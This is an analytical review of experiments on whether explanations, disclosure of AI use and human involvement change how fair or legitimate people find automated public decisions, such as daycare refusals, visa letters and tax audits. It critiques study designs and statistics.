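Accounts of the first experiment differ on whether the type of explanation matters. *Increasing trust in the police* (2021), a news item from ALGOPOL, the research project behind the study, reported that explaining the rationale had a substantial effect on trust, while explaining the process had only a small one. The conference abstract later that year reported limited variation between the types. The final article, *Explanations Increase Citizen Trust in Police Algorithmic Recommender Systems*, concludes that explanations strengthen trust "in any form". The accounts may differ because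 they use different measures, since the article covers trusting beliefs, intentions and behaviour.

The sample was also rather small for detecting differences between types of explanation. If the 717 participants were split equally into four groups, including one that received no explanation, each group had about 179 people. The difference between two groups would then have a standard error of about 0.11 standard deviations, and the experiment would miss a true difference of 0.2 standard deviations about half the time. So although the experiment is good evidence that explanations help, it is weaker evidence that all types help equally.

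The police asked Nieuwenhuizen to apply the results, so she rewrote every message in which the real tool advises against filing. The new messages give a specific reason, for example that the police list the shop as trustworthy or that the buyer has not waited long enough. ALGOPOL reported that 72% of the people whom the tool had advised not to file filed anyway, and that a rationale could cut this to 9.4%, the figure from the experiment. The drop in practice is likely to be smaller, because the 72% comes from real users who believed they had been cheated, while the 9.4% comes from survey participants with nothing at stake. The real users had also already received a less specific explanation.

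Even a large drop would not show that the tool had become more legitimate in the normative sense. The new messages save victims and police some useless paperwork if the list of trustworthy shops is accurate, but if a fraudulent shop has got onto the list, they persuade its victims to give up.

### Five ways to refuse a daycare place

The most detailed evidence comes from *Bridging the Human-Automation Fairness Gap* (Henning and Langenbach, 2024), a paper from the Max Planck Institute for Research on Collective Goods in Bonn. Henning and Langenbach surveyed 4,250 people in Germany, with quotas for age, gender and education. A version of the paper appeared in the *Journal of Empirical Legal Studies* in 2026, according to Erasmus University Rotterdam.

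Each participant read three cases in random order. An Afghan asylum seeker asked to move to a reception centre near his sister, a mother applied for a bilingual daycare place for her daughter, and a graduate in business psychology applied for a master's programme in psychology. The official letter came in one of five versions, and each participant saw the same version in all three cases. In the daycare case, the versions were:

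- the refusal alone;
- the refusal and a sentence saying that the applicable regulations govern the allocation of places, which Henning and Langenbach call a placebo because it explains nothing;
- the refusal and the general rule, which is that allocation depends on the capacity of the chosen centres and aims at care close to home on the desired date;
- the rule and a causal reason, that the centres the mother had chosen had no place available;
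- the rule and a counterfactual reason, that she could have had an offer if she had considered centres further away.

Half the letters were signed by an official, and the rest were unsigned and stated that the decision was fully automated. Participants rated how fair the decision was and how fairly the applicant was treated, each on a scale from 1 to 7, and the researchers averaged the two ratings. The ratings had a correlation of 0.88, so participants hardly distinguished the fairness of the treatment from that of the decision.

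The table shows how many points each kind of reason added to the average rating, compared with a letter that gave no reason. The last three columns combine human and automated decisions.

| Reason in the letter | Human decisions | Automated decisions | Refugee transfer | Daycare place | University admission |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Placebo | 0.39 | 0.30 | 0.21 | 0.34 | 0.51 |
| General rule | 0.34 | 0.48 | 0.40 | 0.69 | 0.17 |
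| Counterfactual | 0.74 | 1.10 | 0.80 | 1.06 | 0.90 |
| Causal | 0.82 | 1.22 | 0.63 | 1.46 | 0.96 |

Reasons about the individual case had by far the largest effect. Those letters also stated the general rule, so the contribution of the individual reason is the letter's total effect minus the effect of the rule. A causal reason added 0.74 points (1.22 − 0.48) to the effect of the rule in automated decisions and 0.48 points in human decisions.

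Causal and counterfactual reasons did about equally well overall, but the causal reason was clearly better in the daycare case, perhaps because the counterfactual sounded like a reproach to the mother for being choosy. The rule did badly in the university case, where its text was much longer. Henning and Langenbach mention information overload as a possible explanation, but the cases differ in too many ways to be sure.

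In this experiment, giving a reason raised perceived fairness more than having a human decide. Compared with an automated letter with no reasons, having a human decide added 0.58 points and giving a causal reason added 1.21. Doing both added 1.40, less than the sum of 1.79, and the interaction (−0.39, standard error 0.13) is unlikely to be due to chance. Once people knew why they lost, a human decision-maker added only about 0.19 points. An automated decision with an individual reason also scored 0.64 points higher than a human decision with none. The human in this experiment made the whole decision, so the result may not carry over to an official who merely approves an algorithm's output or hears an appeal.

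Henning and Langenbach say that individual reasons effectively closed the gap between human and automated decisions in the refugee and university cases. That is convincing for the university case, where the gap with a causal reason was only 0.06 points. In the refugee case it was still 0.18 points. This gap was not statistically significant, but the p-value of 0.166 implies a 95% confidence interval from about −0.07 to 0.43, so a sizeable gap may remain. In the daycare case, the gap was 0.26 points and statistically significant.

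Section 39(2) of the German Administrative Procedure Act exempts some automated decisions from the usual duty to give reasons, which looks odd given that automated decisions gained most from reasons in this experiment. But the decisions tested had simple causes, such as a full daycare centre. Henning and Langenbach leave open how reasons would work when a decision requires discretion or depends on statistical correlations. For example, a visa applicant may object to being told that people with her employment history tend to overstay, even if she would accept being told that a daycare centre is full.

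### Understanding, respect or effort

Explanations might raise ratings because people understand the decision better, feel respected, or see that the agency has made an effort. De Fine Licht and de Fine Licht rely on the first two reasons. The police researchers suggest the third, since participants responded to every kind of explanation.

If explanations work by helping people understand a decision, informative reasons should do better than vague ones, as they did in Germany, and an explanation that reveals something people dislike should lower ratings. *Fairness Perceptions of Algorithmic Decision-Making* (2021), a literature review by Starke and colleagues, describes a 2019 experiment in which explanations lowered perceived fairness when they helped people see that an algorithm had divided things unevenly, and raised it when they showed that people had benefited equally. This is the best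 evidence that people respond to the content of an explanation, because respect and effort can't easily account for the difference when people received an explanation in both cases.

Understanding a system can also give people new reasons to object to it. Loefflad (2023) studied the perceived legitimacy of scoring systems, which rate people's behaviour. When the system was transparent, perceived legitimacy no longer depended on whether the outcome was favourable. But explaining a score also reveals how much the system knows about the person. Transparency made people feel that the system harmed their privacy, which weakened their intention to comply.

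Henning and Langenbach asked participants whether they understood the decision, and the answers correlated highly with the fairness ratings. But the answers may not reflect actual understanding. Participants answered both questions after reading the letter, and someone who thinks a refusal unfair may call it incomprehensible out of annoyance. Factual questions would test understanding better, such as whether the mother would have received a place at a centre further away.

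Respect is harder to test because an individual reason both explains why the mother was unsuccessful and suggests that somebody, or at least something, looked at her application. The German results could be due to either the information or the respect. To separate the two, a researcher could send some people a curt letter with the reason, others a considerate letter with the same reason, and a third group a considerate letter with no reason. If respect accounts for most of the effect, the third group should rate the decision as nearly as legitimate as people who receive a full explanation do.

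The evidence that effort matters is that different explanations had similar results in the police study. But a process explanation also informs people and may make them feel respected, and the study had no uninformative explanation for comparison. The German study included one as a placebo, and it produced a much smaller gain than individual reasons did. Effort alone therefore can't account for the results, though it may account for the placebo's gain.

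The automated letters are also evidence against the effort explanation. Individual reasons raised perceived legitimacy more in these letters than in the signed ones, even though the automated letters stated that no official had dealt with the case. This isn't conclusive, because readers may have given the agency credit for building a system that can explain itself. A researcher could test this by telling some participants that the law requires the agency to give reasons and that the software produces them at no cost. The information would stay the same, but any gain from apparent goodwill or effort should shrink.

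People often infer respect from effort, so it may be impossible to separate the two completely. On present evidence, the content of an explanation does matter, which is of more practical use to an agency. A friendlier template is therefore a poor substitute for a specific reason.

### Empty and false explanations

The placebo sentence explained nothing, yet it produced about a quarter of the gain from a causal reason in automated decisions (0.30 of 1.22 points) and almost half in human decisions (0.39 of 0.82). The results also varied by case. When a human decided, individual reasons did no better than the placebo for university admission, and the placebo did not reliably do better than a letter without reasons for the refugee's transfer.

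The sentence does give some information, however, because it states that the authority followed its regulations. Readers should be able to take that for granted, but it may reassure one who suspects favouritism, and in Tyler's terms it is a claim to neutrality. A purer placebo would repeat the refusal in other words, for example, "We cannot offer you a place because no offer is possible."

Henning and Langenbach connect their placebo to a 1978 experiment by Ellen Langer, Arthur Blank and Benzion Chanowitz, who had someone ask to jump the queue at a photocopier. An empty reason worked about as well as a real one when the person had a few pages to copy, but it did not help when the job was larger. If the same holds for public decisions, empty explanations would work best on people with little at stake, which includes everyone who answers a survey about a fictional applicant. A mother who has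 lost a daycare place may well notice that the explanation she received is empty.

None of the experiments with public decisions described above deliberately compared a true explanation with a false one. In a sense, though, they already show the effect of a plausible false explanation. The mother and the daycare centres are invented, and participants cannot check whether the centres were full, so they would give the same rating if the letter were a lie. The gain of more than a point therefore depends on people believing the reason, whether or not it is true.

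Explanations can also persuade people to follow incorrect recommendations, as they did in a 2021 study by Van der Waa and colleagues that Selten, Robeer and Grimmelikhuijsen cite in *Just Like I Thought*.

Whether people would notice a false explanation, and what they would then think of the agency, remains untested. An experimenter could give participants an applicant's file and a refusal letter that cites either the correct income or a figure that contradicts the file. The experimenter would record how many people noticed the error, then point it out to the rest and ask for a second rating. If ratings fell below those for a letter with no reasons, false explanations would be a bad risk even for an agency that cared only about its reputation. If few people noticed the error, the agency would have little to fear from the applicants themselves.

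A true explanation can still mislead. When a machine-learning system is too complex to explain directly, a common substitute is a counterfactual, which only has to identify a change that would have produced a different result. Henning and Langenbach note that several counterfactuals are often available and that choosing between them is difficult. Some involve things the person cannot change, and one may even reveal that the system relied on a criterion the law forbids. An agency could then choose a different true counterfactual, and the applicant would never learn of the unlawful criterion.

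She can't detect this from the letter, however well she understands it, but an independent expert with access to the system might. That is a reason to require accessibility even where it does little for public trust.

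## When does disclosure lower legitimacy?

Most experiments on explanations test people who already know that an algorithm was involved. Henning and Langenbach's automated letters, for instance, all stated that software had made the decision, and those that gave a reason scored higher than those without one. This finding is useful to an agency that must disclose that it uses software, but it doesn't show whether the agency would have scored even higher by never mentioning the software.

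### Silence, disclosure and explanation

To find out whether disclosure lowers legitimacy, a researcher has to compare a letter that mentions the algorithm with a letter about the same decision that leaves it out. To find out whether an explanation helps, both letters should mention the algorithm and only one should explain the decision. The two comparisons can easily point in opposite directions, as in this invented example for a visa refusal:

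| What the letter contains | Average legitimacy rating (1 to 5) |
|---|---|
| The refusal, with no mention of an algorithm | 3.4 |
| The refusal and a sentence disclosing the algorithm | 2.9 |
| The refusal, the disclosure and an explanation | 3.5 |

Disclosure lowers perceived legitimacy by 0.5 points here, and the explanation raises it by 0.6. Researchers who left out the middle letter would find a difference of only 0.1 and might conclude that transparency hardly matters.

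An agency could also give the reason for a decision without mentioning the software. In the German experiment, a letter with a causal reason still scored slightly higher if an official had signed it. If readers assume that a person made the decision when a letter doesn't mention software, an agency that cared only about its ratings would explain its refusals and conceal the algorithm. The benefit of explaining a decision is therefore not an argument for disclosing the algorithm, unless the reason is itself a risk score, which an agency can hardly cite without revealing its source.

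### Trust in people who admit to using AI

Oliver Schilke and Martin Reimann of the University of Arizona ran 13 experiments, with more than 5,000 participants, on how disclosing AI use affects trust, and found that it lowered trust in every one. According to Ober (2025), in *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows*, trust fell by 16% among students who learned that a professor had used AI for grading, by 18% among investors when a firm's advertisements disclosed AI use, and by 20% among clients of graphic designers. Trust fell even when people said that AI had only proofread the work or that a human had reviewed its output.

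Neither Ober nor the researchers' own account, *Being honest about using AI at work makes people trust you less* (Schilke and Reimann, 2025), describes a government decision. Grading comes closest, because a professor has authority over students, who cannot choose someone else to grade their essays.

A later article, *How Does AI Disclosure Shape Trust?* (Schilke and Reimann, 2026), tries to explain the loss. In its main experiment, 94 people imagined working in a warehouse and read a notice in which the managing director dismissed a colleague. One group learned that he had drafted it with ChatGPT, while the other saw only a loading symbol. Average trust in the director was 2.38 with the disclosure and 2.81 without it, a drop of about 15%. This is similar to the earlier drops, but the sample was small and the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about 0.04 to 0.82 points.

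Schilke and Reimann think the loss of trust begins when an observer finds the use of AI unusual. In their account, the observer then scrutinises the person who used it, judges that person less committed to the job and less sincere, and so trusts them less. The participants' ratings fit this sequence. But the experiment randomised only the disclosure, so it cannot establish the order of the later steps, as the researchers acknowledge. A participant who came to dislike the director might have rated him lower on every measure.

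In this account, surprise is more relevant to public decisions than sincerity. A dismissed colleague may want some sign that the director wrote to him personally, but few people look for sincerity in a tax assessment. Drivers probably expect a speeding fine to come from a machine, so disclosure should do little harm there. It should do more harm in an assessment of a child, which parents probably expect a social worker to make. If surprise is the cause, the loss should also shrink as automation becomes routine, which Schilke and Reimann consider possible. However, they found a loss even among people who knew AI well and used it often. Those people may still have thought it out of place in the particular task.

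Schilke and Reimann also use "legitimacy" in a somewhat different sense, to mean that conduct fits social norms, and measure it through ratings of typicality, commitment and authenticity. People can accept a benefits decision as rightful even if it is unusual. Schilke and Reimann's experiments are strong evidence that disclosure can reduce trust in a person, but weaker evidence about how it affects the legitimacy of a public authority.

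At least one public body has nevertheless drawn lessons from the Arizona experiments. *The AI Transparency Trap*, published by Van Buren County, Michigan, warns that telling residents about the use of AI could damage the county's credibility. The county describes using AI to draft reports, analyse data and manage public communications. The experiments mostly concern work that people expect a professional to do, so they are a reasonable guide to how residents might react to an AI-drafted report, but less so to how they might react to a decision about their benefits.

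The loss from disclosure may also be small compared with the software's benefit. HealthDay's *Adults Prefer Messages Written by AI in Communication With Doctors* describes a study in which people were 0.30 points more satisfied with replies to patients drafted by AI than with those drafted by humans. Disclosing the AI lowered satisfaction by 0.09 points compared with saying nothing. An agency whose old letters were hard to follow might likewise gain more from AI drafting than it loses by disclosing it.

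### What job candidates did

*No Thanks, Dear AI!* (Keppeler, 2024) reports a preregistered field experiment with 2,000 participants, designed with a public organisation. It tested disclosure in employer-driven recruitment, where the employer approaches suitable people instead of waiting for applications. Significantly fewer candidates showed interest in an offer when the organisation disclosed that it had used an AI application.

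The abstract does not give the size of the drop, but we can estimate from the sample size how large it had to be to count as "significantly" lower. If half the candidates learned about the AI and about 10% of candidates normally show interest, a fall of roughly 2.6 percentage points would be statistically significant. The organisation would then lose about a quarter of its interested candidates.

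Keppeler also explored how well the application worked and found that it could predict how managers would judge a candidate's fit for the job. This means candidates lost interest when they learned about a tool that seemed to work reasonably well. However, predicting managers' judgments is not the same as finding good staff, and the application may reproduce the managers' prejudices.

The working paper *AI-Enabled Job Markets & Market Participation* reports a larger field experiment with 4,562 jobseekers. One group learned that AI had matched them with employers, another learned that a human had, and a control group received no information about the source. Participation was about a quarter lower in the AI group than in either of the others. Because the control group participated about as much as the human group, jobseekers apparently assumed that a person had done the matching, or at least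 did not suspect software strongly enough to act on it. If recipients of official letters make the same assumption, disclosing automation would surprise them.

Neither experiment measured legitimacy. A candidate may think it proper for software to contact her and still not reply, because she takes an automated message as a sign that hundreds of other people received one. The working paper examines how AI changes jobseekers' expectations of competition. Candidates also lose little by dropping out, while someone who needs housing benefit will apply even if she dislikes the procedure.

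### Openness before algorithms

Research had found that transparency has mixed effects on trust in government before studies turned to algorithms. The Living Library's *Does transparency lead to trust?*, an overview of earlier research, found several cases in which transparency appeared to reduce trust. It adds that lower trust is sometimes the better result, because checks and balances exist partly for governments that do not deserve trust.

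The school experiments by Jenny de Fine Licht, Daniel Naurin and their colleagues give one reason for the mixed effects. They compared open decision-making with decisions made behind closed doors, some of which were carefully justified afterwards. The justification alone could raise acceptance. Opening the process raised acceptance more than justification did only when participants behaved much as theorists of deliberative democracy would want, which rarely happens in ordinary meetings.

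*Latent transparency and trust in government* (Grimmelikhuijsen, Piotrowski and Van Ryzin, 2020) considers another reason. People may value being able to look at government information and still react badly to what they find there. The article's subtitle calls the results of its two survey experiments "unexpected", so this idea is better treated as a hypothesis than an established explanation. In a thesis at Bocconi University, Ripamonti draws a related distinction between the act of disclosure and the information disclosed, and notes that most studies have concentrated on how people process the information. The distinction matters for algorithms because a one-sentence notice conveys both that the agency is being open and that a machine took part.

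*Can Sunlight Disperse Mistrust?* (Wang and Guan, 2023) combined 436 estimates from 49 studies of government transparency and citizens' trust. The average effect was positive and statistically significant but small by the usual standards, at 0.13. If this is a correlation, transparency accounts for less than 2% of the variation in trust. The studies contributed about nine estimates each on average, and estimates from the same study are not independent, so they provide less evidence than 436 independent estimates would.

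Disclosing an algorithm can lower trust even if transparency has a small positive effect on average. Publishing a budget tells people more about something they already knew existed, whereas disclosing an algorithm may show them that they were wrong to think a person had read their file.

### When transparency changes the grounds for a judgement

Research on scoring systems shows that comparing average ratings can miss an effect of transparency altogether. In *Factors Influencing Perceived Legitimacy of Social Scoring Systems*, Loefflad, Chen and Grossklags (2023) put strangers into small communities and introduced a scoring system meant to teach them to behave fairly. All the participants knew about the scoring, but the researchers varied how much they revealed about how it worked. This is close to comparing an algorithm that an agency only discloses with one that it also explains.

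After the experiment, participants rated the system's legitimacy, the fairness of its procedure, how favourable their experience had been and how much they felt it had harmed their privacy. The researchers analysed the answers with structural equation models, which estimate several regressions together and so can trace an effect through an intermediate step. For example, a good score might make people think the procedure was fair, which might in turn make the system seem legitimate.

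Transparency removed the link between a favourable outcome and perceived legitimacy, but an average can hide that change. In a hypothetical example, winners rate an opaque system at 4.0 and a transparent one at 3.5, while losers rate them at 2.8 and 3.3. With equal numbers of winners and losers, both systems average 3.4, so an experiment that reported only averages would show no effect. It would miss the half-point increase among losers, the people whose acceptance an authority most needs.

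The sense of privacy harm that came with transparency made participants less satisfied and less willing to comply. This sense had neither effect when the mechanism was opaque, probably because people cannot object to the use of particular data until they learn of it. A letter from a benefits agency might therefore persuade a claimant that the agency treated her fairly, but also alarm her by showing that it had compared her bank records with her electricity use.

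The researchers controlled how much participants learned about the scoring, but not how fair or intrusive participants found it, so the paths between those perceptions are correlations. The stakes were also low, which further limits the evidence. Still, the privacy result suggests that explaining an algorithm is not always better than merely disclosing it.

### Promises that the system is safe

When agencies disclose that they use an automated system, they often add assurances that it is lawful, unbiased and under human supervision. Bjorn Kleizen, Wouter Van Dooren, Koen Verhoest and Evrim Tan tested such assurances in two online survey experiments on government AI projects, published in 2023. Members of the public read about six kinds of measures: legal compliance, ethics built into the design, limits on data collection, a human in the loop, non-discrimination and technical robustness. This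 information had little or no effect on people's trust, their view of the projects' trustworthiness or their support for the projects. Privacy concerns and existing trust in government and in AI predicted people's answers much better.

In recruitment, assurances about AI may do harm. The University of Kansas article *Job applicants suspicious of AI, so less said the better, research shows* reports a survey of nearly 250 people by Cameron Piercy and Rebecca Baumler, who advise hiring managers not to try to convince applicants that AI is unbiased, because applicants won't believe it and may resent the attempt.

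Together with the experiments on explanations, these results suggest that people respond to information about a case and largely ignore general claims about a system. A mother told that "the centres you chose have no places" could call the centres to check, but she could not check the claim that "our algorithm does not discriminate", which she would expect any agency to make. The German placebo sentence, which referred to the applicable regulations, did raise ratings a little, but it appeared in a letter about a particular decision, so readers may have taken it as a reason for that decision.

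The safeguards may still be worth having, since an audit that removes a bias from a fraud detection system benefits the people the system would have wrongly flagged, whether or not it raises perceived legitimacy.

### When somebody else reveals the algorithm

However, concealing the use of AI may lower trust more than disclosing it if the concealment is discovered. Schilke and Reimann found that trust fell furthest when a third party exposed someone's use of AI, for example with an AI detector. They conclude that disclosure may be the better policy.

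A little algebra shows how disclosure can both lower trust and be the safer choice. Let *a* be the loss of trust from using an algorithm, *h* the credit for admitting it and *c* the further loss from having hidden it. Compared with people who never learn about the algorithm, those who learn of it from the agency change their rating by *h* − *a*, and those who learn of it from somebody else change theirs by −(*a* + *c*). If *p* is the probability of exposure, concealment is the worse choice when

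*p* > (*a* − *h*) / (*a* + *c*).

With invented values of 0.6 for *a*, 0.2 for *h* and 0.4 for *c*, disclosure lowers legitimacy by 0.4 points and exposure lowers it by 1.0. Concealment therefore lowers an agency's expected legitimacy more than disclosure does if the chance of exposure is above 40%.

The same reasoning may explain why disclosure raised perceived legitimacy in the Finnish child protection experiment. If every respondent read that an algorithm had assessed the family, and only the authority's openness about it varied, they were comparing an honest authority with a secretive one. The loss from using the algorithm would cancel out, leaving a difference of *h* + *c* in favour of disclosure. A survey can easily produce this result by telling respondents what the authority hides from the family. In practice, a family that is not told about the algorithm does not make this comparison.

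A public agency probably faces a high chance of exposure, because one system may produce thousands of letters and a single court case, leak or freedom of information request can reveal all of them. Such requests can also produce awkward answers. According to AlgorithmWatch's *Could AI Chatbots influence a Government's Decisions?*, Germany's digital minister, Karsten Wildberger, spoke of using chatbots for one to two hours a day to structure his thinking. When AlgorithmWatch asked about this, his ministry replied that he did not use chatbots at all in his capacity as minister.

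Officials may still be tempted to risk leaving the software out of their letters. Disclosure loses some legitimacy with every letter, while exposure may come years later, when somebody else runs the agency. The extra loss from concealment may also be smaller than it was in Arizona, because an agency that omits software from its letters but lists it in a public register conceals less than an employee who passes off a chatbot's text as his own. An experiment could measure that extra loss by showing some people a refusal letter that does not mention the software, followed by a news report that reveals it, and showing others a letter that discloses it.

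Where the law requires disclosure, as it does in Finland for decisions made by software alone, an agency has no such choice.

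## How much human involvement do people want?

An agency that must disclose its software can still choose how much of the work to leave to its staff. In most experiments, people rate decisions more favorably once a human has the final say, but ratings level off as human involvement increases further. This pattern doesn't fit a simple preference for humans, which would raise ratings with every step away from full automation.

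### Four ways to combine an official and an algorithm

Yoan Hermstrüwer and Pascal Langenbach compared four arrangements in *Fair governance with humans and machines* (2023). They recruited 1,598 people in the United States through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small paid online tasks. Each participant read about three public decisions. The police predicted which parts of a city were at risk of violent crime, a school estimated whether applicants would graduate, and an immigration officer placed refugees according to their chances of finding work in a particular location. Each participant saw only one of these arrangements, in all three cases:

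- human alone, where officials analyse the case and decide;
- high involvement, where an algorithm makes a prediction but officials always do their own analysis before deciding;
- low involvement, where officials have the final say but usually rely on the algorithm and analyse only some cases themselves;
- algorithm alone, where no human can override the result.

Participants rated the fairness of the procedure from 1 to 7. They did not learn how any case ended, so the differences in their ratings cannot be explained by how favourable the outcomes were.

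| Arrangement | Policing | School admissions | Refugee placement | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human alone | 4.51 | 5.15 | 5.00 | 4.89 |
| Algorithm with high human involvement | 5.02 | 5.29 | 5.29 | 5.20 |
| Algorithm with low human involvement | 4.74 | 4.86 | 4.94 | 4.84 |
| Algorithm alone | 4.50 | 4.70 | 4.71 | 4.64 |

Across the three cases combined, high involvement scored significantly better than every other arrangement, and full automation scored significantly worse. Full automation still scored above the midpoint of 4, so on average participants thought it less fair than the alternatives but not unfair.

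Officials analyse every case both under high involvement and when a human decides alone. The two arrangements differ only in whether there is an algorithm, so the table's lower rating for a human alone is not evidence that people can have too much human involvement. Adding an algorithm when officials already analyse every case raises the rating by 0.31 points (5.20 − 4.89). When there is already an algorithm, moving from low to high human involvement raises it by 0.36 (5.20 − 4.84). An agency that moves from a human alone to an algorithm with low involvement gains the 0.31 and loses the 0.36, so its rating barely changes.

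The relative effects of the algorithm and human diligence differ between the cases. In policing, the algorithm added 0.51 points and the officer's diligence 0.28, so an algorithm with low human involvement scored 0.23 points higher than an officer alone, although that difference could be due to chance. In school admissions, the algorithm added only 0.14 points and diligence 0.43, and human decision-makers alone scored significantly higher than an algorithm with low human involvement. One possible reason is that an admissions board made the school's decision, while a single officer made the decision in the other two cases.

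Hermstrüwer and Langenbach conclude that people are relatively open to moderate delegation, because low human involvement did about as well as a human alone. This is a fair reading of the average, but it does not hold for school admissions. The average difference also has a margin of error of about 0.2 points, given about 400 people in each group and the standard deviation of 1.55 that the researchers assume in their power analysis. The true advantage of a human alone over low involvement could therefore be as large as a quarter of a point, about the size of the measured gap between a human alone and full automation.

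High involvement saves no work, because staff still analyse every case, and the agency also has to pay for the algorithm. Participants did not have to weigh these drawbacks. They may also have liked the idea of two assessments rather than the mixture of human and machine as such. A study could test this by adding a version in which two officials analyse each case independently. If that version scored as well as high involvement, the 0.31 points the algorithm added would be due to its providing a second opinion.

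The sample is another limitation. Almost two-thirds of the participants were men, and more than three-quarters reported a college or professional degree.

### A recommendation and a final decision

*Humans versus machines* (Kern, Gerdon and colleagues, 2022) has the best sample in this area. In July 2021, it collected fairness ratings from 3,930 members of the German Internet Panel, which recruits at random from the population. Respondents judged four kinds of decision: bank decisions on credit or special products, employer decisions on hiring or dismissal, decisions on early release from prison, and employment agency decisions on support or cuts to benefits.

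Each case had three versions, with different degrees of automation. In the employment agency's case, a computer program held data on a job seeker's past periods of work and unemployment. In the mainly human version, an employee compared these data with those of people who had successfully completed a support measure, then decided whether to offer the job seeker a place. In the second version, the program made the comparison and recommended a decision, but the employee made the decision. In the third, the program made both the comparison and the decision. Respondents rated the fairness and acceptability of the procedure on four-point scales.

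On average, participants thought an automated recommendation followed by a human decision was about as fair as a mainly human decision, and fairer than full automation. They cared little whether a person or a computer did the analysis, as long as a person made the decision.

This seems to contradict the American result, in which the official's own analysis mattered a good deal, but the wording of the descriptions may explain the difference. American respondents who read about low involvement were told that the official usually relied on the algorithm alone. German respondents were told only that an employee made the final decision, so they could imagine a careful one. People may assume officials are diligent until they learn otherwise. If so, an agency can expect the German result when it announces that staff make the final decision, and something closer to the American one if a newspaper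 reports that staff rarely examine the cases themselves.

Every version of the German experiment involved software, even the mainly human one, in which a program supplied the data. The experiment can therefore show that ratings level off between a recommendation and a mainly human decision, but not how people would rate a decision made without software.

Ratings also differed between the four kinds of decision. For banks, respondents rated a recommendation as fairer than a mainly human decision. The gap between full automation and a mainly human decision was wider in the other three cases, and full automation did particularly badly in hiring and prison release. Kern and colleagues think people may find banking and unemployment decisions easier to standardise. Roughly half of the variation in ratings was between respondents, with some rating every system generously and others harshly. The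 effect of having a human decide also varied from person to person.

The fairness and acceptability ratings had a rank correlation of 0.91. This is some evidence that we can learn about legitimacy from experiments that asked only about fairness, although respondents may have given the same answer to both questions to save effort.

A promise of human involvement can itself affect trust. In an online experiment, Naomi Aoki of the University of Tokyo found that the assurance that "humans are still in the decision loop" raised people's initial trust in an AI system. Kleizen and colleagues tested a human in the loop as one of six assurances about government AI projects, but found little or no effect. A statement about who makes the decision may be more convincing than one more item among a project's merits. Such an assurance is easy for an agency to give, but the trust it wins is deserved only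 if the humans catch the system's errors, which none of these experiments examined.

### When politicians have the last word

Officials apply rules made by others, but *Artificial Intelligence for EU Decision-Making* (Starke and Lünich, 2020) examined a different kind of decision, the division of the European Union's annual budget. In April 2019, 572 members of a German volunteer panel read one of three accounts, in which EU politicians decided on the budget, an AI system decided on it, or the system proposed a budget that the politicians then passed. All three included the same chart of how the money would be spent.

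Starke and Lünich measured input, throughput and output legitimacy separately, on scales from 1 to 5. The table shows how each arrangement's scores differed from those when politicians decided alone.

| Dimension | AI proposes, politicians decide | AI decides |
|---|---|---|
| Input | −0.262 | −0.494 |
| Throughput | −0.070 (not significant) | −0.346 |
| Output: the process will reach its goals | −0.083 (not significant) | −0.223 |
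| Output: acceptance of the decision | +0.025 (not significant) | −0.347 |

(For the acceptance of a decision that the AI proposed, the paper's text has −0.25 where its table has +0.025. Only the second figure fits the other differences.)

Throughput and output legitimacy level off once politicians have the last word, but input legitimacy falls with each step towards automation. This makes sense because a budget drafted by software leaves voters less to influence, even if their representatives pass it. Even when politicians decided alone, input legitimacy scored only 1.90 out of 5, so respondents did not think that process gave them much of a say either.

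In a check of whether they had understood the text, respondents rated how automated each process was. They gave the mixed arrangement 4.16 out of 5, close to the 4.52 for full automation and far from the 2.11 for politicians alone. Yet they judged the mixed procedure about as fair and appropriate as the purely political one. People can apparently believe that software did most of the work and still accept the process because someone with authority approved the result.

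The experiment has limits. The panel's volunteers were unusually well educated. Two of the three groups had fewer than 200 people, so although the measured difference in throughput legitimacy was small, the true difference could be as large as −0.27. The experiment also tested a budget decision rather than a decision about a person, so its result for input legitimacy is weak evidence about visas or benefits.

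Starke and Lünich had expected AI to do well on output legitimacy, but it did not. *How do citizens perceive the use of Artificial Intelligence in public sector decisions?* (Haesevoets, Verschuere and Van Severen, 2024) reports three British studies whose respondents thought that AI, like human experts, contributed more to output legitimacy than to input or throughput legitimacy. The two results are compatible, because AI's contribution can be largest on output and still be smaller than a politician's. The British respondents also thought that AI added less legitimacy than human decision-makers did.

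Respondents in the British studies wanted AI to have considerably less influence than politicians, citizens or experts, and preferred that it advise these people rather than make decisions by itself. They did not want to exclude it entirely, according to Haesevoets and colleagues, and thought it more suitable for decisions with little ideological content. The EU budget involves many ideological choices, so it may have been a hard case for an algorithm.

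### Dividing up the caseload

An agency can also divide its cases between people and software instead of having people supervise the software. Decuypere and Van de Vijver (2023) of the University of Antwerp examined this in *Survey experiment*, using two studies of tax audits. Participants imagined that a tax administration had chosen 100 people for a fraud check. Depending on the version, a tax auditor selected 20, 50 or 80 of them and an AI system selected the rest.

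The 2,366 respondents in the second study rated two aspects of procedural fairness higher when the software made a larger share of the selections. On a scale from 1 to 7, the rating for suppressing bias rose from 4.42 when the software selected 20 people to 4.63 at 50 and 4.82 at 80. The ratings for consistency were 4.36, 4.47 and 4.64. The gap on bias was larger in the first study, where the version dominated by software scored 4.88 and the one dominated by auditors scored 3.87.

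Human involvement was therefore a disadvantage on bias and consistency, yet the division of work had no significant effect on ratings of the procedure's overall fairness. Respondents may have seen another merit in the auditor that made up for this disadvantage, or they may have noticed the software's advantages but given them little weight.

In Decuypere and Van de Vijver's second study, the preferred division between humans and software was half and half, though participants disagreed a lot. This is not a reliable guide to how the work should be divided, because people also tend to choose half and half when they have no firm view, and an average of 50% can come from one group that wants 20% and another that wants 80%. In the first study, professionals wanted the software to make 72% of the selections, compared with 55% for students, although the researchers had predicted that professionals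 would be more reluctant.

None of these versions included a human check on the software's choices. Where auditors were involved, they selected other taxpayers, which did not help those the software had selected. The experiment therefore shows how people judge splitting the work between auditors and software, not how they judge letting auditors override the software.

### What people think the human adds

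People might want a human involved for at least three reasons: a human may make the decision more accurate, notice what is unusual about a case, or be accountable for the result. These experiments directly measured only accuracy.

Hermstrüwer and Langenbach asked participants to rate the accuracy of the underlying prediction from 1 to 7. High human involvement scored 5.20, low involvement 5.01, a human alone 4.90 and an algorithm alone 4.83. Perceived accuracy accounted for a considerable part of the advantage that high involvement had over a human alone, but practically none of the penalty for full automation. Participants rated an algorithm alone as less fair than a human alone, even though they thought the two were about equally accurate.

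Statistics on how rarely an agency's software errs may not do much to win people over, because many people who believe that the software is right still object to its deciding alone. The evidence is not conclusive, because participants rated accuracy after fairness, and their first answer may have influenced the second. A better experiment would state the error rate in the description and vary it at random. A British conjoint experiment on visas and parking permits comes closer to this, since it varied human involvement together with other features of the system.

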